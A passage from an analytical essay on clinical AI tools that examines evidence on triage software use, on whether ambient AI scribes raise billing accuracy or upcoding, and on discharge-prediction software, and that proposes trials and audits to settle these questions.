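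Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a physician opened it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. A physician with a 60% chance of using it for a patient at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue for the decline. Fatigue may well explain why physicians used SHAKED less late in a shift, but it doesn't explain why they used it less in the fourth week than in the first, because physicians are tired at the end of their shifts in every week. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or they learned which patients it could help with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when they were consulting a radiologist. The decline within a shift could also have another cause, since a physician who is about to go home is mostly finishing with patients she has already assessed and has less need of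 suggestions about what might be wrong with them.

The researchers found no adverse events, but the study was too small to establish that SHAKED is safe. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with the tool, a harm that affects one patient in 400 might not have appeared. The reviewers' assessment of 100 outputs is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. If a physician never opens the software, its advice can't help or harm the patient.

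The hospital's own account described much larger gains than the study found. Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (July 2026) reported the developers' claims that SHAKED had cut admission time by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The article doesn't explain how either figure was calculated. The developers may have measured something different or covered a later period, but the study had a comparison group.

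The article also describes a young woman with paralysis on one side of her face. Her physicians were preparing for a stroke when SHAKED flagged her complicated dental work from two weeks earlier, and a specialist found a severe gum infection. This is a believable example of how well an LLM can find an important fact in a long record that nobody has time to read. Nobody knows how many records contain such a fact, or how often the software raises a false suspicion.

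Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, worries that physicians will come to depend on it. He compared the effect to what navigation apps have done to drivers' sense of direction, according to *Humans make more mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet published in partnership with the hospital. Shelly wants such systems to leave a step in the reasoning for the physician to complete. That might protect physicians' skills, but it would also take more of their time, and the physicians in the study were already using SHAKED less and less.

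### A trial that could answer the question

To find out whether following triage advice helps patients, researchers would have to have the software calculate a recommendation for every patient but display it only on randomly chosen shifts. Randomizing shifts makes more sense than randomizing patients, because moving one patient up the queue makes another wait longer, and that second patient shouldn't be in the comparison group. Researchers would also have to follow everyone who came in during each shift, including those who gave up and left.

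The nurse should record her own triage level before she sees the software's recommendation, at least for a random sample of patients. Researchers could then identify the patients on whom she and the software disagree. They could find the same kind of patient on the shifts without advice, because the software still calculates recommendations on those shifts but hides them.

Among those patients, a simple formula estimates what following the advice does:

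effect of following the advice = (rate of harm when shown − rate of harm when hidden) / (share given the advised level when shown − share given it when hidden)

Suppose the software rates a group of patients as more urgent than the nurse first did. If the nurse doesn't see the advice, 10% of them are still moved to the more urgent level, and 4.0% suffer serious harm. If the nurse sees it, 50% are moved up and 3.2% suffer serious harm. Dividing the change in harm by the change in the share moved up gives −0.8 / 0.4 = −2 percentage points, so following the advice prevents serious harm to about one in 50 of the patients it moves up. This assumes that the advice affects patients only through their triage level. That wouldn't hold if, for example, a physician also saw the advice and ordered different tests, or if moving these patients up changed how long the others in the group waited.

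Researchers should make the same calculation separately for patients the software rates as less urgent. The benefit for them would be a shorter visit, and the danger a missed illness. If both groups are averaged together, many slightly faster visits could obscure a serious harm.

The trial's outcomes should include deaths, delays in treating conditions such as strokes, and unexpected transfers to intensive care. Admission is a poor choice because the tool predicts it and could influence it. The trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 1.0% to 0.8% of all patients, and more if it randomized shifts instead of patients. A trial of this size is feasible, since the three departments that introduced TriageGO had about 175,000 visits during the study periods. Agweyu and colleagues randomized clinicians and followed up their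 patients in busy Kenyan clinics with far less money than an American hospital system has. The trial should last much longer than four weeks, because physicians' use of SHAKED fell by more than half in that time.

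## Does coding software make records more accurate or only more expensive?

A wrong billing code can go unnoticed unless someone compares the claim with what happened at the visit, and few people have a reason to do that. A triage error, by contrast, may come to light when the patient gets worse in the waiting room.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a January 2026 workshop where hospitals and insurers discussed billing software. According to Axios, both sides accepted that coding intensity had risen, especially in 2025 as ambient scribes spread, but they disagree about why. Hospitals say the software records work that physicians always did but often failed to bill for. Insurers say it makes the same patients look sicker. Each side could be right about different visits, but the claims would look the same in either case.

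### From the conversation to the claim

Suppose the 74-year-old woman recovers from her pneumonia and sees her own physician two weeks later. Office visits, like emergency visits, have five payment levels. Since 2021, physicians have chosen the level based on either the complexity of their decisions or the time they spent. Roughly, following up on one settled problem supports level 3, while managing two stable chronic illnesses and renewing a prescription supports level 4.

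An AI scribe records a visit in which a patient and her clinician mostly discuss her cough, but her heart failure and kidney disease also come up. The software drafts a note, and some products also suggest diagnoses and a billing level for the visit. Futurism's *AI Is Causing Healthcare Costs to Surge* gives an example from Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health. In it, a physician talks with a patient about a urinary infection but doesn't list it as a diagnosis, and the software prompts the physician to decide whether to add it.

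Adding heart failure to the record of the woman's visit could correct the record or exaggerate it. If the physician checked her ankles for swelling and renewed her heart medicine, the physician managed the heart failure and may count it toward the visit level. If the woman only mentioned that her cardiologist had changed a pill, the physician did not manage it. The draft might list heart failure in both cases, and a physician reading quickly could easily miss the exaggeration because the woman does have heart failure.

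The physician's signature is the main safeguard. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes software at Stanford that fills in four sections of the note within minutes, including the physical examination and the plan. Another section of the template records that the clinician reviewed the note. An auditor can see from this that the clinician claims to have checked the draft, but not how carefully. In *Policy brief*, Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) urge hospitals to turn off any setting that accepts suggestions automatically and to make clinicians actively review diagnoses and billing details.

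After the physician signs the note, a coder may compare the codes with it. The coder wasn't at the visit and usually has no recording of it, so if the note describes an examination that never took place, she will probably find the code well supported. The insurer then receives a claim with the codes but not the note. It can request the record, but it would be reading the same note the coder read. An error in the signed note can therefore pass every later check, because those checks compare the claim with that note.

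It is hard to say how often people catch such errors, because none of the main billing studies discussed below counted how many suggested diagnoses clinicians deleted or how many suggested codes coders rejected. Luann Racher, an obstetrician at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that she and her colleagues review their notes before the billing team gets them, and that the goal is never to upcode. Her account describes how the process should work but doesn't measure how well it does. A software company's case study featuring her hospital credits a different tool with $5.3 million a year in new revenue.

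Even a high edit rate wouldn't be reassuring on its own, because a physician could fix the wording of every draft without ever deleting a diagnosis. It would be more useful to count deleted diagnoses, separating those that would have raised the payment from those that wouldn't, and then check whether the deletions were right.

### The hospitals' case and the insurers' case

Hospitals can point to underdocumentation by tired physicians. DuPre says in Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* that burned-out clinicians often document the minimum the bill requires, so the visit is typically billed at level 3 even when the work was more complex. Dai and colleagues also consider underdocumentation common, and cite a study at Texas Oncology in which the average number of documented diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1 with ambient scribes. If the extra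 diagnoses are correct, the next physician to treat the patient has a better record, regardless of the effect on the bill.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also argues that patients really are sicker, because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved out of hospital wards. It reports that hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex their patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate this index from the DRGs they bill, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. The movement of simpler cases is a better argument. If a patient who once spent a night in hospital now goes to a clinic, the remaining hospital patients are sicker on average, and the clinic's patients may be too.

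Insurers reply that if patients were sicker, they should be getting more treatment. A hospital that records twice as many serious complications should normally provide more transfusions, intensive care or nursing time. If it doesn't, an insurer can reasonably question whether it should pay more.

Some of the best evidence for the insurers' case comes from companies that sell scribes. Abridge published results from Riverside Health in Virginia, which reported 11% more RVUs and 14% more of the diagnoses that raise risk scores after adopting the company's scribe. A case study of another scribe, Suki, found 7% more level 4 visits and 5% more level 5 visits among established patients, which brought in an average of $1,004 per clinician a month. These companies want hospitals to expect a large return, so they may present their most successful customers. Hospital managers also want such returns.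 A research director quoted by Advisory Board described a medical information officer who once called scribes "magic" and now wants "coding uplift." Hospitals that want more money may still be right that they were underbilling.

### More visits and higher payment per visit

The most careful study of scribes and billing comes from the University of California San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,202,734 outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. During that time, 698 of the physicians adopted an ambient scribe. The study compared changes in each adopter's billing with changes in other physicians' billing over the same weeks.

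Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than they otherwise would have (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75). They had 0.80 more visits a week and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. The share of claims that insurers denied did not change. Holmgren and colleagues valued the extra RVUs at $3,044 a year per physician at 2025 Medicare rates. At the 2026 rate of $33.40 per unit, the same RVUs would be worth about $3,140.

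On UCSF's figures, roughly half of this gain came from seeing more patients, which has nothing to do with coding, and half from billing more per visit. Adopters' weekly RVUs rose by 5.8% and their visits by 2.8%, so RVUs per visit rose by about 2.9% (1.058 / 1.028 = 1.029). The split is imprecise because the confidence interval for extra visits runs from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

Insurers also pay for the extra visits, but a patient saw a physician at each one. The dispute is over the increase in RVUs billed per visit. Holmgren and colleagues adjusted for visit length, so longer visits are unlikely to explain it. But they counted all the RVUs billed for a visit, so a physician who used the time she saved on typing to perform a small procedure would also have raised the average. They say they can't tell whether the increase reflects more services, more accurate coding or upcoding.

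UCSF studied its own physicians, who chose whether and when to use the scribe software. Before they started using it, adopters' billing had moved in parallel with other physicians' billing, so a lasting difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the results. But a physician who was about to take on more clinic work might have started using the software for that reason.

A larger study at five academic centers found that clinicians who used a scribe each had 0.49 more visits a week and $167 more revenue a month, according to Advisory Board. That comes to about $79 per extra visit, less than Medicare pays for an ordinary level 3 visit in a physician's office. The extra visits could therefore account for all the new revenue, and higher coding may have added little. Advisory Board belongs to Optum, which advises hospitals and is part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, so it has business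 interests on both the hospital and insurer sides.

The lack of extra denials at UCSF is weak evidence that the codes were accurate. Insurers deny many claims for reasons unrelated to the visit level, such as a missing approval or an expired policy. They usually decide without reading the note, and if they do read it, an exaggerated note will support an exaggerated code. An insurer that pays a level 4 visit at the level 3 rate may not record a denial. UCSF's data also end in April 2025, before some of the insurer responses described below. In its summary, UCSF goes too far in reporting that the gains came "without compromising documentation quality," since the study didn't examine the quality of the notes.

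### A hundred visits that move up one level

An example with Medicare's 2026 values shows how small changes add up. Medicare assigns 1.30 RVUs to the physician's work in a level 3 office visit with an established patient, and 1.92 to a level 4 visit. Suppose a practice has 1,000 level 3 visits, and after it buys a scribe 100 of them become level 4:

100 × (1.92 − 1.30) = 62 extra RVUs

62 × $33.40 ≈ $2,071

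This covers only the physician's work. Medicare also pays for running the practice, which brings the full difference to roughly $40 per visit in a physician's office, or about $4,000 for the 100 visits.

The extra $4,000 that Medicare now pays corrects an underpayment if all 100 visits deserved level 4 from the start, and is an overpayment if none of them did. Spending rises by the same amount in either case, so a rise in spending can't show whether the records became more accurate.

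In the example, moving 100 visits in 1,000 from level 3 to level 4 raises the average by 0.062 RVUs per visit. If the UCSF researchers counted only units for physicians' work, as their averages suggest, their increase of 0.04 would require about 65 visits in 1,000 to move. A physician who sees 29 patients a week would bill about two more level 4 visits a week. She might not notice the change, and an auditor looking at her claims would have trouble telling it from chance.

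### Six health systems and a change in the rules

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers a longer period. Trilliant, a data company, chose six large health systems that had announced they were adopting ambient scribes, then measured how often the systems billed office visits at level 4 or 5.

| Share of visits at levels 4 and 5 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 |
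|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 51.3% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| System B | 42.9% | 57.6% | 40.9% | 52.7% |
| System C | 60.5% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 72.9% |
| System D | 44.5% | 63.7% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| System E | 47.5% | 67.0% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| System F | 43.7% | 60.2% | 47.8% | 57.7% |

Trilliant reports the increase as 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established patients. These changes are large, but LLM-based scribes barely existed for much of this period, and Trilliant had no comparison group of systems without them.

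The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in January 2021. Physicians no longer had to document a set amount of history and examination, and could instead base the level on the complexity of their decisions or on total time. Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022) describes a study of 303,547 clinicians at 389 organizations from September 2020 to April 2021. Levels 4 and 5 became more common as soon as the rules changed, and level 3 became less common. Notes did not get longer, and clinicians spent no less time on them. Visit levels can therefore rise quickly without new documentation software, and Trilliant's six-year comparison includes this jump.

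An earlier Trilliant analysis found that level 4 visits by established patients at physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of the total between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the measure differs from the one used for the six systems, but it suggests that much of the increase was happening everywhere.

Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, a period throughout which the new rules applied. High-level visits by established patients still became more common for every broad group of diagnoses. In the group that includes check-ups and follow-up care, their share rose from 46.6% to 62.9%, while for ear diseases it rose only from 33.1% to 35.0%. The scribes may have contributed, but so may sicker patients and physicians who took several years to get used to the rules.

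Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that physicians used to underbill and software follows the rules more consistently. It argues that fraud would require some kind of conspiracy across unrelated health systems, but several companies could independently design software that suggests a higher level in doubtful cases. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, says there is no hard evidence either way and that hospitals are generally the company's main customers. A better test would check whether visit levels rose soon after each system introduced its scribe, compared with systems that didn't have one yet.

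### The Blue Cross estimates

Insurers have focused on hospital stays, where a single extra diagnosis can be worth thousands of dollars. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, studied claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. They work with Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the insurers' association, and these insurers save money if hospitals bill for less severe cases.

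The researchers looked at types of stay for which the DRG depends on recorded complications. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of stays coded as complicated rose by 13 percentage points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points in the other hospitals. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and the researchers attribute about a fifth of that rise to coding intensity.

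Hospitals chosen because their coding grew fastest will always show fast growth, some of it due to chance, but the rise continued over three years, so chance is unlikely to explain most of it. The greater weakness is that the researchers didn't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. Luke Chalker of Blue Health Intelligence told TechTarget that they connected the increase to AI because sudden changes at some hospitals coincided with the spread of the software and had no obvious medical explanation.

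Recorded severity was also rising before hospitals had LLMs. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite federal inspectors who found a steady shift toward more severe and expensive Medicare stays between 2014 and 2019. Trilliant cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019. AI may have sped up a practice that human coders and older software had already made profitable, but the Blue Cross analysis can't show by how much.

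The paper is more convincing on whether the recorded illness matched the care. It examined anemia caused by blood loss after childbirth, a diagnosis that can move a hospital stay into a higher-paying billing group.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia recorded, hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion given, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
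| Anemia recorded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion given, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The hospitals with fast growth started at about half the rate of the others, so part of the rise could be a correction of earlier underrecording. This explanation works less well once their rates pass 8%. Transfusions are an imperfect check on the diagnosis, because physicians use iron to treat many women who have milder anemia. The hospitals may have begun to record real but milder cases. The diagnosis would then be accurate, but the insurer would still be paying a rate intended for patients who need more care.

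One insurer had an obstetrician review charts from a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established criteria for the condition. This is the insurers' strongest evidence because someone looked at the patients' records. But the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the reviewer worked for the insurer. The account also omits the number of charts reviewed and how many cases at ordinary hospitals would have met the same criteria.

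BCBSA, the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, used the research to publicize a much larger estimate that about $2.3 billion in spending might be linked to more aggressive coding with AI ($663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care). Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study* describes these figures as national projections and calls the outpatient part "exposure." HFMA (2026), the association of healthcare finance managers, nonetheless reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" the $2.3 billion.

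That wording overstates the evidence, because more than 70% of the total is outpatient spending and the analysis by Wennberg and colleagues covers only inpatient claims. Even the inpatient estimate depends on the assumption that a rise in coding without a matching rise in care comes from AI. The $2.3 billion is better understood as a guess at how much coding the insurers find suspicious than as an estimate of what AI costs.

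A newer BCBSA analysis, from September 2026, put the added cost of rising coding intensity at about $942 million over two years. Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI* reports that $653 million of this came from some 55,000 additional cases coded as complex, at about $11,800 each. Hospitals with the fastest growth coded more bowel operations as complex, yet their patients' rates of intensive care use, transfusion and repeat operations, and their time in hospital, were similar or lower. Much sicker surgical patients would probably have needed more of at least one of these. The analysis still links AI to the change mainly through timing. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports software companies' response that their tools are correcting years of underdocumentation.

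### How accurate the codes are

In July 2026, the GAO found few independent studies of scribes and coding tools, so there is little independent evidence on their accuracy. It reports one software company's claim that its product coded with more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital health system, and that the system's emergency departments saved over $1 million a year in coding costs.

The meaning of an accuracy figure like 95% depends on what was measured. If it is the share of individual codes that are right, a claim with ten codes has only about a 60% chance of being entirely correct (0.95 to the power of 10), assuming the errors are independent. If "right" means matching the codes chosen by the hospital's own coders, the software may reproduce their mistakes. Codes that accurately reflect the note can also be wrong because the note is wrong. Software that correctly codes a documented examination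 that never happened would still score well on most of these tests.

The direction of the errors matters for payment as much as their number. Suppose 10 notes in 100 leave out a diagnosis and another 10 include one that doesn't belong. Software that looks only for missing diagnoses could fix the first 10, halving the number of wrong notes, and the hospital could truthfully report that its records had become more accurate. But every correction would raise the bill, and all the remaining errors would favor the hospital. Prompts like those DuPre describes could easily work this way, unless the software also questions diagnoses the physician has already listed.

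AI scribes don't always add diagnoses to the record. In *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, physicians recorded a depression-related diagnosis in 9% of visits with an ambient AI scribe, compared with 12% of concurrent visits without a scribe and 12% with a human one. Antidepressant prescriptions did not clearly differ. Patients who agree to be recorded may differ from those who don't, or may say less about their mood. The software may also have left out something the physician would have written down, and a missed case of depression could matter more to a patient than an overbilled visit.

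The hospital or practice that submits a claim is responsible for its codes, no matter who or what suggested them. National Law Review's *AI in Medical Documentation and Coding* warns that unsupported claims to federal programs can lead to repayment demands and, depending on what the provider knew, to liability under the False Claims Act. Fear of that law may have led some physicians to bill at lower levels than their care justified. If a scribe gives them better documentation, they may feel safer billing the correct level, which would make coding more accurate but also mean insurers pay more.

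### Downcoding by insurers

Insurers have begun to act before better evidence is available. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna Better Health has introduced similar reviews. Other insurers compare a physician's billing levels with those of colleagues who treat similar patients. Advisory Board estimates that physicians lose an average of about $50 per downgraded visit.

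This response is understandable, because for many visits reading the note would cost an insurer more than it would save, and there is real evidence that some providers overbill. The AHA objects that insurers often reduce the payment without looking at the record, then reverse the decision when the hospital appeals. It also accuses insurers of upcoding in their own Medicare Advantage plans, citing an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that hospitals code accurately.

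Downcoding can restore the old level of spending and still make payments less accurate. Suppose that before a practice adopted a scribe, it billed 400 of 1,000 visits at level 4. All 400 were correct, but another 60 visits billed at level 3 should have been level 4. The scribe raises 100 visits to level 4, of which those 60 are correct and the other 40 are not. An insurer then lowers 100 of the 500 level 4 visits at random, without reading the notes. On average, it will lower 92 correct visits and 8 incorrect ones.

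| | Visits paid too little | Visits paid too much | Total paid at the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scribe | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| With the scribe | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| With the scribe and random downcoding | 92 | 32 | 124 |

The insurer pays the same total as before the scribe, but it pays for twice as many visits at the wrong level. Real programs try to select suspicious claims, so they should do better than chance, and physicians can appeal. Still, an insurer that looks mainly at how many high-level visits a physician bills will also penalize those who treat complicated patients.

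A small practice without a scribe may suffer most, because it never received the extra revenue and has fewer staff to write appeals. The Peterson institute notes that rural and independent hospitals have been slower to adopt such tools, so general payment cuts could move money away from them. Large health systems can buy better software and improve their notes until their claims pass the insurer's test.

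By April 2026, according to the Peterson institute, several insurers had paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after opposition from physicians and scrutiny by state regulators. The institute doesn't name the insurers, so this isn't evidence that Cigna ended its program. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI. Participants in the Peterson workshop generally preferred reducing the price of high-level visits as they become more common. That would control spending without a dispute over every claim, but it would also cut payments to physicians whose coding hadn't changed.

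### An audit that could settle the dispute

Claims data can't distinguish work that previously went unbilled from exaggeration, however many claims researchers analyze. Someone has to check the bills for a sample of visits against what actually happened. Dai and colleagues suggest random audits that compare recordings with signed notes. To measure the software's effect, the audits would also need to include visits where it wasn't used.

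A health system could record visits for all consenting physicians and patients, then randomly assign each physician to receive no AI draft, a draft with suggested diagnoses and visit levels, or a draft without those suggestions. If billing rose only in the group with suggestions, the suggestions would be the likely cause. A similar rise in both AI groups would suggest that the fuller notes were responsible.

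Independent clinicians and coders would listen to the recordings, check the test results and decide which diagnoses and billing level each visit supported. They shouldn't know whether the physician used AI, and AI drafts often have a recognizable style, so they should decide before seeing the note or the bill. Two people should review each visit separately, because experienced coders can disagree and the study should measure how often. A recording can't capture a silent examination, so physicians in every group would have to state their findings aloud.

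The results might look like one of these invented patterns, in which each wrong bill is off by one level:

| Per 1,000 visits | Billed too low | Billed correctly | Billed too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the scribe | 150 | 800 | 50 |
| With the scribe, if it recovers underbilled work | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| With the scribe, if it exaggerates | 150 | 700 | 150 |

The scribe raises spending by the same amount in both cases, but the share of correct bills rises in one and falls in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overbilled visits from 5% to 10%, researchers would need to audit about 435 visits in each group, and more if many came from the same physicians. This audit would cost much less than a trial of triage software, which would need more patients because serious harm is rare.

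For hospital stays, the auditors would also have to judge whether the patient met the medical criteria for each added diagnosis and whether it affected her care. They should review anemia cases both at ordinary hospitals and at those with the fastest growth. Neither the insurer nor the hospital should choose the charts.

The main obstacle is that some scribes don't keep their recordings. Patients may prefer that, and hospitals have good privacy reasons to allow it. With patients' consent, a study could keep recordings for a few months and destroy them when the audit ends. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are leading a nationwide study of ambient scribes and coding intensity. Even without recordings, it could improve on existing comparisons, especially if the researchers learn exactly when each hospital introduced its software.

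## Does a predicted discharge date inform the decision or make it?

A predicted discharge date can change a patient's later care because staff start acting on it while the patient is still ill, whereas a billing code records care that has already happened. Once a nursing facility has held a bed for a woman with pneumonia and her daughter has taken a day off work, it is harder to keep her in the hospital longer. The prediction can therefore influence when she leaves, even if everyone agrees that the decision is her physician's.

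The influence of a predicted discharge date depends on who uses it and what happens to them if the patient stays longer. A hospital physician may lose nothing by ignoring the date, while an insurer's case manager may have her performance measured against it.

### Readiness, length of stay and readmission risk

Discharge software can estimate three different things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the woman has been in the hospital for four days. Her readiness to leave depends on her condition today, such as whether she can breathe without extra oxygen and take her antibiotics as tablets. Her expected length of stay, perhaps six days, is estimated from how long similar patients stayed. Her readmission risk, perhaps 18%, is the chance that she will be back within 30 days if she leaves now.

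All three estimates can be accurate at once. She may be ready to leave on day four even though similar patients usually stay six days. Many of those patients were waiting for a nursing facility bed, and a model that predicts length of stay reflects such delays as well as medical need.

A model trained on past discharges can also learn the effects of Medicare's payment rules. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2016) studied long-term care hospitals, which receive about $13,000 more from Medicare once a stay reaches a threshold number of days. Discharges rise substantially after that day, and the extra patients who leave then are relatively healthier, which suggests that some could have left earlier. The researchers found no compelling evidence of an effect on deaths. A model trained on these discharges could predict them very accurately, but its predictions would reflect the payment threshold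 as much as the patients' recovery.

A readmission risk of 18% today isn't enough for the physician to decide whether to keep the woman in the hospital. The physician also needs to know how much another day would reduce that risk. If it would still be 17% tomorrow, waiting achieves little. The effect of another day is hard to estimate from past records because physicians keep sicker patients longer, so a simple comparison of short and long stays could make long stays look dangerous.

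### What an extra day is worth

Suppose that another day in the hospital would cost the hospital $1,000 and reduce the woman's chance of readmission by 3 percentage points. If she comes back, treating her again will cost $9,000. The effect of the extra day on the hospital's finances is:

gain = fall in readmission risk × hospital's loss from a readmission − cost of the day

All the amounts here are invented, including a payment of $10,000 for a second stay and a penalty of $40,000.

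| How the payer treats a readmission | Effect of one readmission on the hospital | Effect of the extra day on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for the second stay | Gains $1,000 | Loses $1,030 |
| It pays for the second stay but imposes a penalty | Loses $39,000 | Gains $170 |
| One payment covers the first stay and any readmission | Loses $9,000 | Loses $730 |

Carey (2014) reports in *Measuring the Hospital Length of Stay/Readmission Cost Trade-off* that when Medicare began paying by the stay, hospitals responded largely by shortening stays. Readmissions were also expensive for payers. In New York State, nearly 15% of initial hospital stays in 2008 led to another within 30 days. The New York State Health Foundation (2011) put the cost of those readmissions at $3.7 billion, or 16% of all hospital costs.

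MedPAC's *A path to bundled payment around a hospitalization* (2008), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended paying less to hospitals with relatively high readmission rates for certain conditions. Medicare began doing this in October 2012 for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. In the first year it penalized 2,217 hospitals, 307 of them by the maximum of 1% of their regular Medicare payments. The maximum later rose to 3%.

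The penalties may have reduced readmissions. Infection Control Today's *Hospital Readmission Rates Decrease Following Passage of Affordable Care Act Financial Penalties* describes a 2016 analysis that associated the penalties with lower readmission rates, with the largest reductions at the hospitals that had performed worst. But some hospitals with unusually bad results would have improved anyway. A hospital can also lower its recorded rate by keeping a returning patient under observation instead of admitting her.

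The program's design also has problems. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Does Not Provide the Right Incentives*, a theoretical study, argues that the penalty for excess readmissions is too high, while a cap on the total penalty can weaken the incentive to improve. Hospitals that do better than expected receive no bonus. In the study's model, hospitals may all make no effort, because Medicare compares them with each other and none falls behind if none improves.

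The nursing facility and the insurer each have a financial interest in the discharge date. Suppose software predicts that the woman will need 17 days in a nursing facility, and her Medicare Advantage plan pays the facility $500 a day. The facility earns more if she stays longer. If a readmission would cost the plan $10,000, the plan saves money on average by ending her stay a day early, as long as that raises her chance of readmission by less than 5 percentage points.

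The hospital could side with either of them. If Medicare pays the facility separately and penalizes the hospital for readmissions, the hospital benefits when the facility keeps her until she is unlikely to come back. If the hospital receives a single payment that also covers her post-acute care, it benefits from a shorter stay at the facility. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *The Association between Bundled Payment Participation and Changes in Medical Episode Outcomes* that bundled payments of this kind have been associated with shorter nursing-facility stays and stable quality.

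### Software that recommends a discharge day

*Higher Quality and Lower Cost from Improving Hospital Discharge Decision Making* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with software that advises physicians each day on whether to discharge a surgical patient. The researchers, three economists and the surgeon John Sweeney, built the software from the records of 3,202 patients at a large teaching hospital in the southeastern United States.

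The software estimates the patient's chance of an unplanned readmission within 30 days if she leaves that day. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, medications, scans, transfusions and data about the area where she lives. When the researchers tested the underlying model on patients it had not learned from, it rated a patient who came back as riskier than one who did not about 78% of the time.

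Cox and colleagues then set a target for each type of operation, 10% below the hospital's past readmission rate. The software compares the target with its estimate and with an 80% confidence interval, a range that allows for uncertainty in the estimate:

- If the estimate is above the target, the recommendation is "Do Not Discharge Patient."
- If the estimate is below the target but the top of the interval is above it, the software displays "Physician Judgment."
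- If the whole interval is below the target, the recommendation is "Discharge Patient."

For a patient whom the researchers call Lucy Doe, the software recommended against discharge on day 8, left the decision to the physician on day 9 and first recommended discharge on day 11. If her target risk were 15%, the software would leave the decision to the physician at an estimate of 13% with an upper limit of 17%, but would recommend discharge at an estimate of 11% with an upper limit of 14%. It also shows a graph of her estimated risk on each day so far and charts of the six clinical measurements that most affect the estimate.

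*Fit as a Fiddle or Sick as a Dog*, by Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, describes the objective as the shortest stay that keeps readmissions within the target. Meeting that objective involves a value judgment as well as a prediction. A patient with a 14% readmission risk could go home under a 15% target but not under a 12% target, so a cautious hospital and one that is short of beds could use the same model with different targets.

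The model also has the problem of selective labels, which made it hard to judge physicians' testing for heart attacks. Cox and colleagues had data on 48,889 hospital days. On more than 90% of those days the patient did not leave, so nobody knows whether a discharge that day would have led to a readmission. The model has to estimate the risk of discharging a patient early from the outcomes of patients whom physicians thought well enough to go.

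### From opt-in to opt-out

The experiment tested whether 20 resident physicians and 105 fourth-year medical students would use the software. They made discharge decisions about 30 past patients from copies of the patients' electronic records. Each patient first appeared between one and four days before the software would recommend discharge, so a simple rule such as "send everyone home on day five" would not have worked well.

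Participants earned $5 for each patient they discharged who was not readmitted. Each participant could make at most 30 discharges, so a discharge that led to a readmission used up a chance to earn money. Some 54 participants also had a limit of 45 simulated days, to imitate the pressure on beds in a crowded hospital.

The researchers compared three groups. The first had only the patients' records. The second also had the software's advice, but a patient stayed in the hospital unless the participant chose to discharge her, as in ordinary practice. In the third, the opt-out group, the software's recommendation was the default, and a participant who disagreed had to click a button to overrule it and enter reasons.

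| | Records only | Advice, opt-in | Advice, opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 | 40 |
| Average stay before any readmission | 7.8 days | 7.2 days | 6.7 days |
| Readmitted, all patients | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% |
| Readmitted, high-risk patients | 13.5% | 12.7% | 10.8% |
| Earnings per simulated day | $2.83 | $3.15 | $3.62 |

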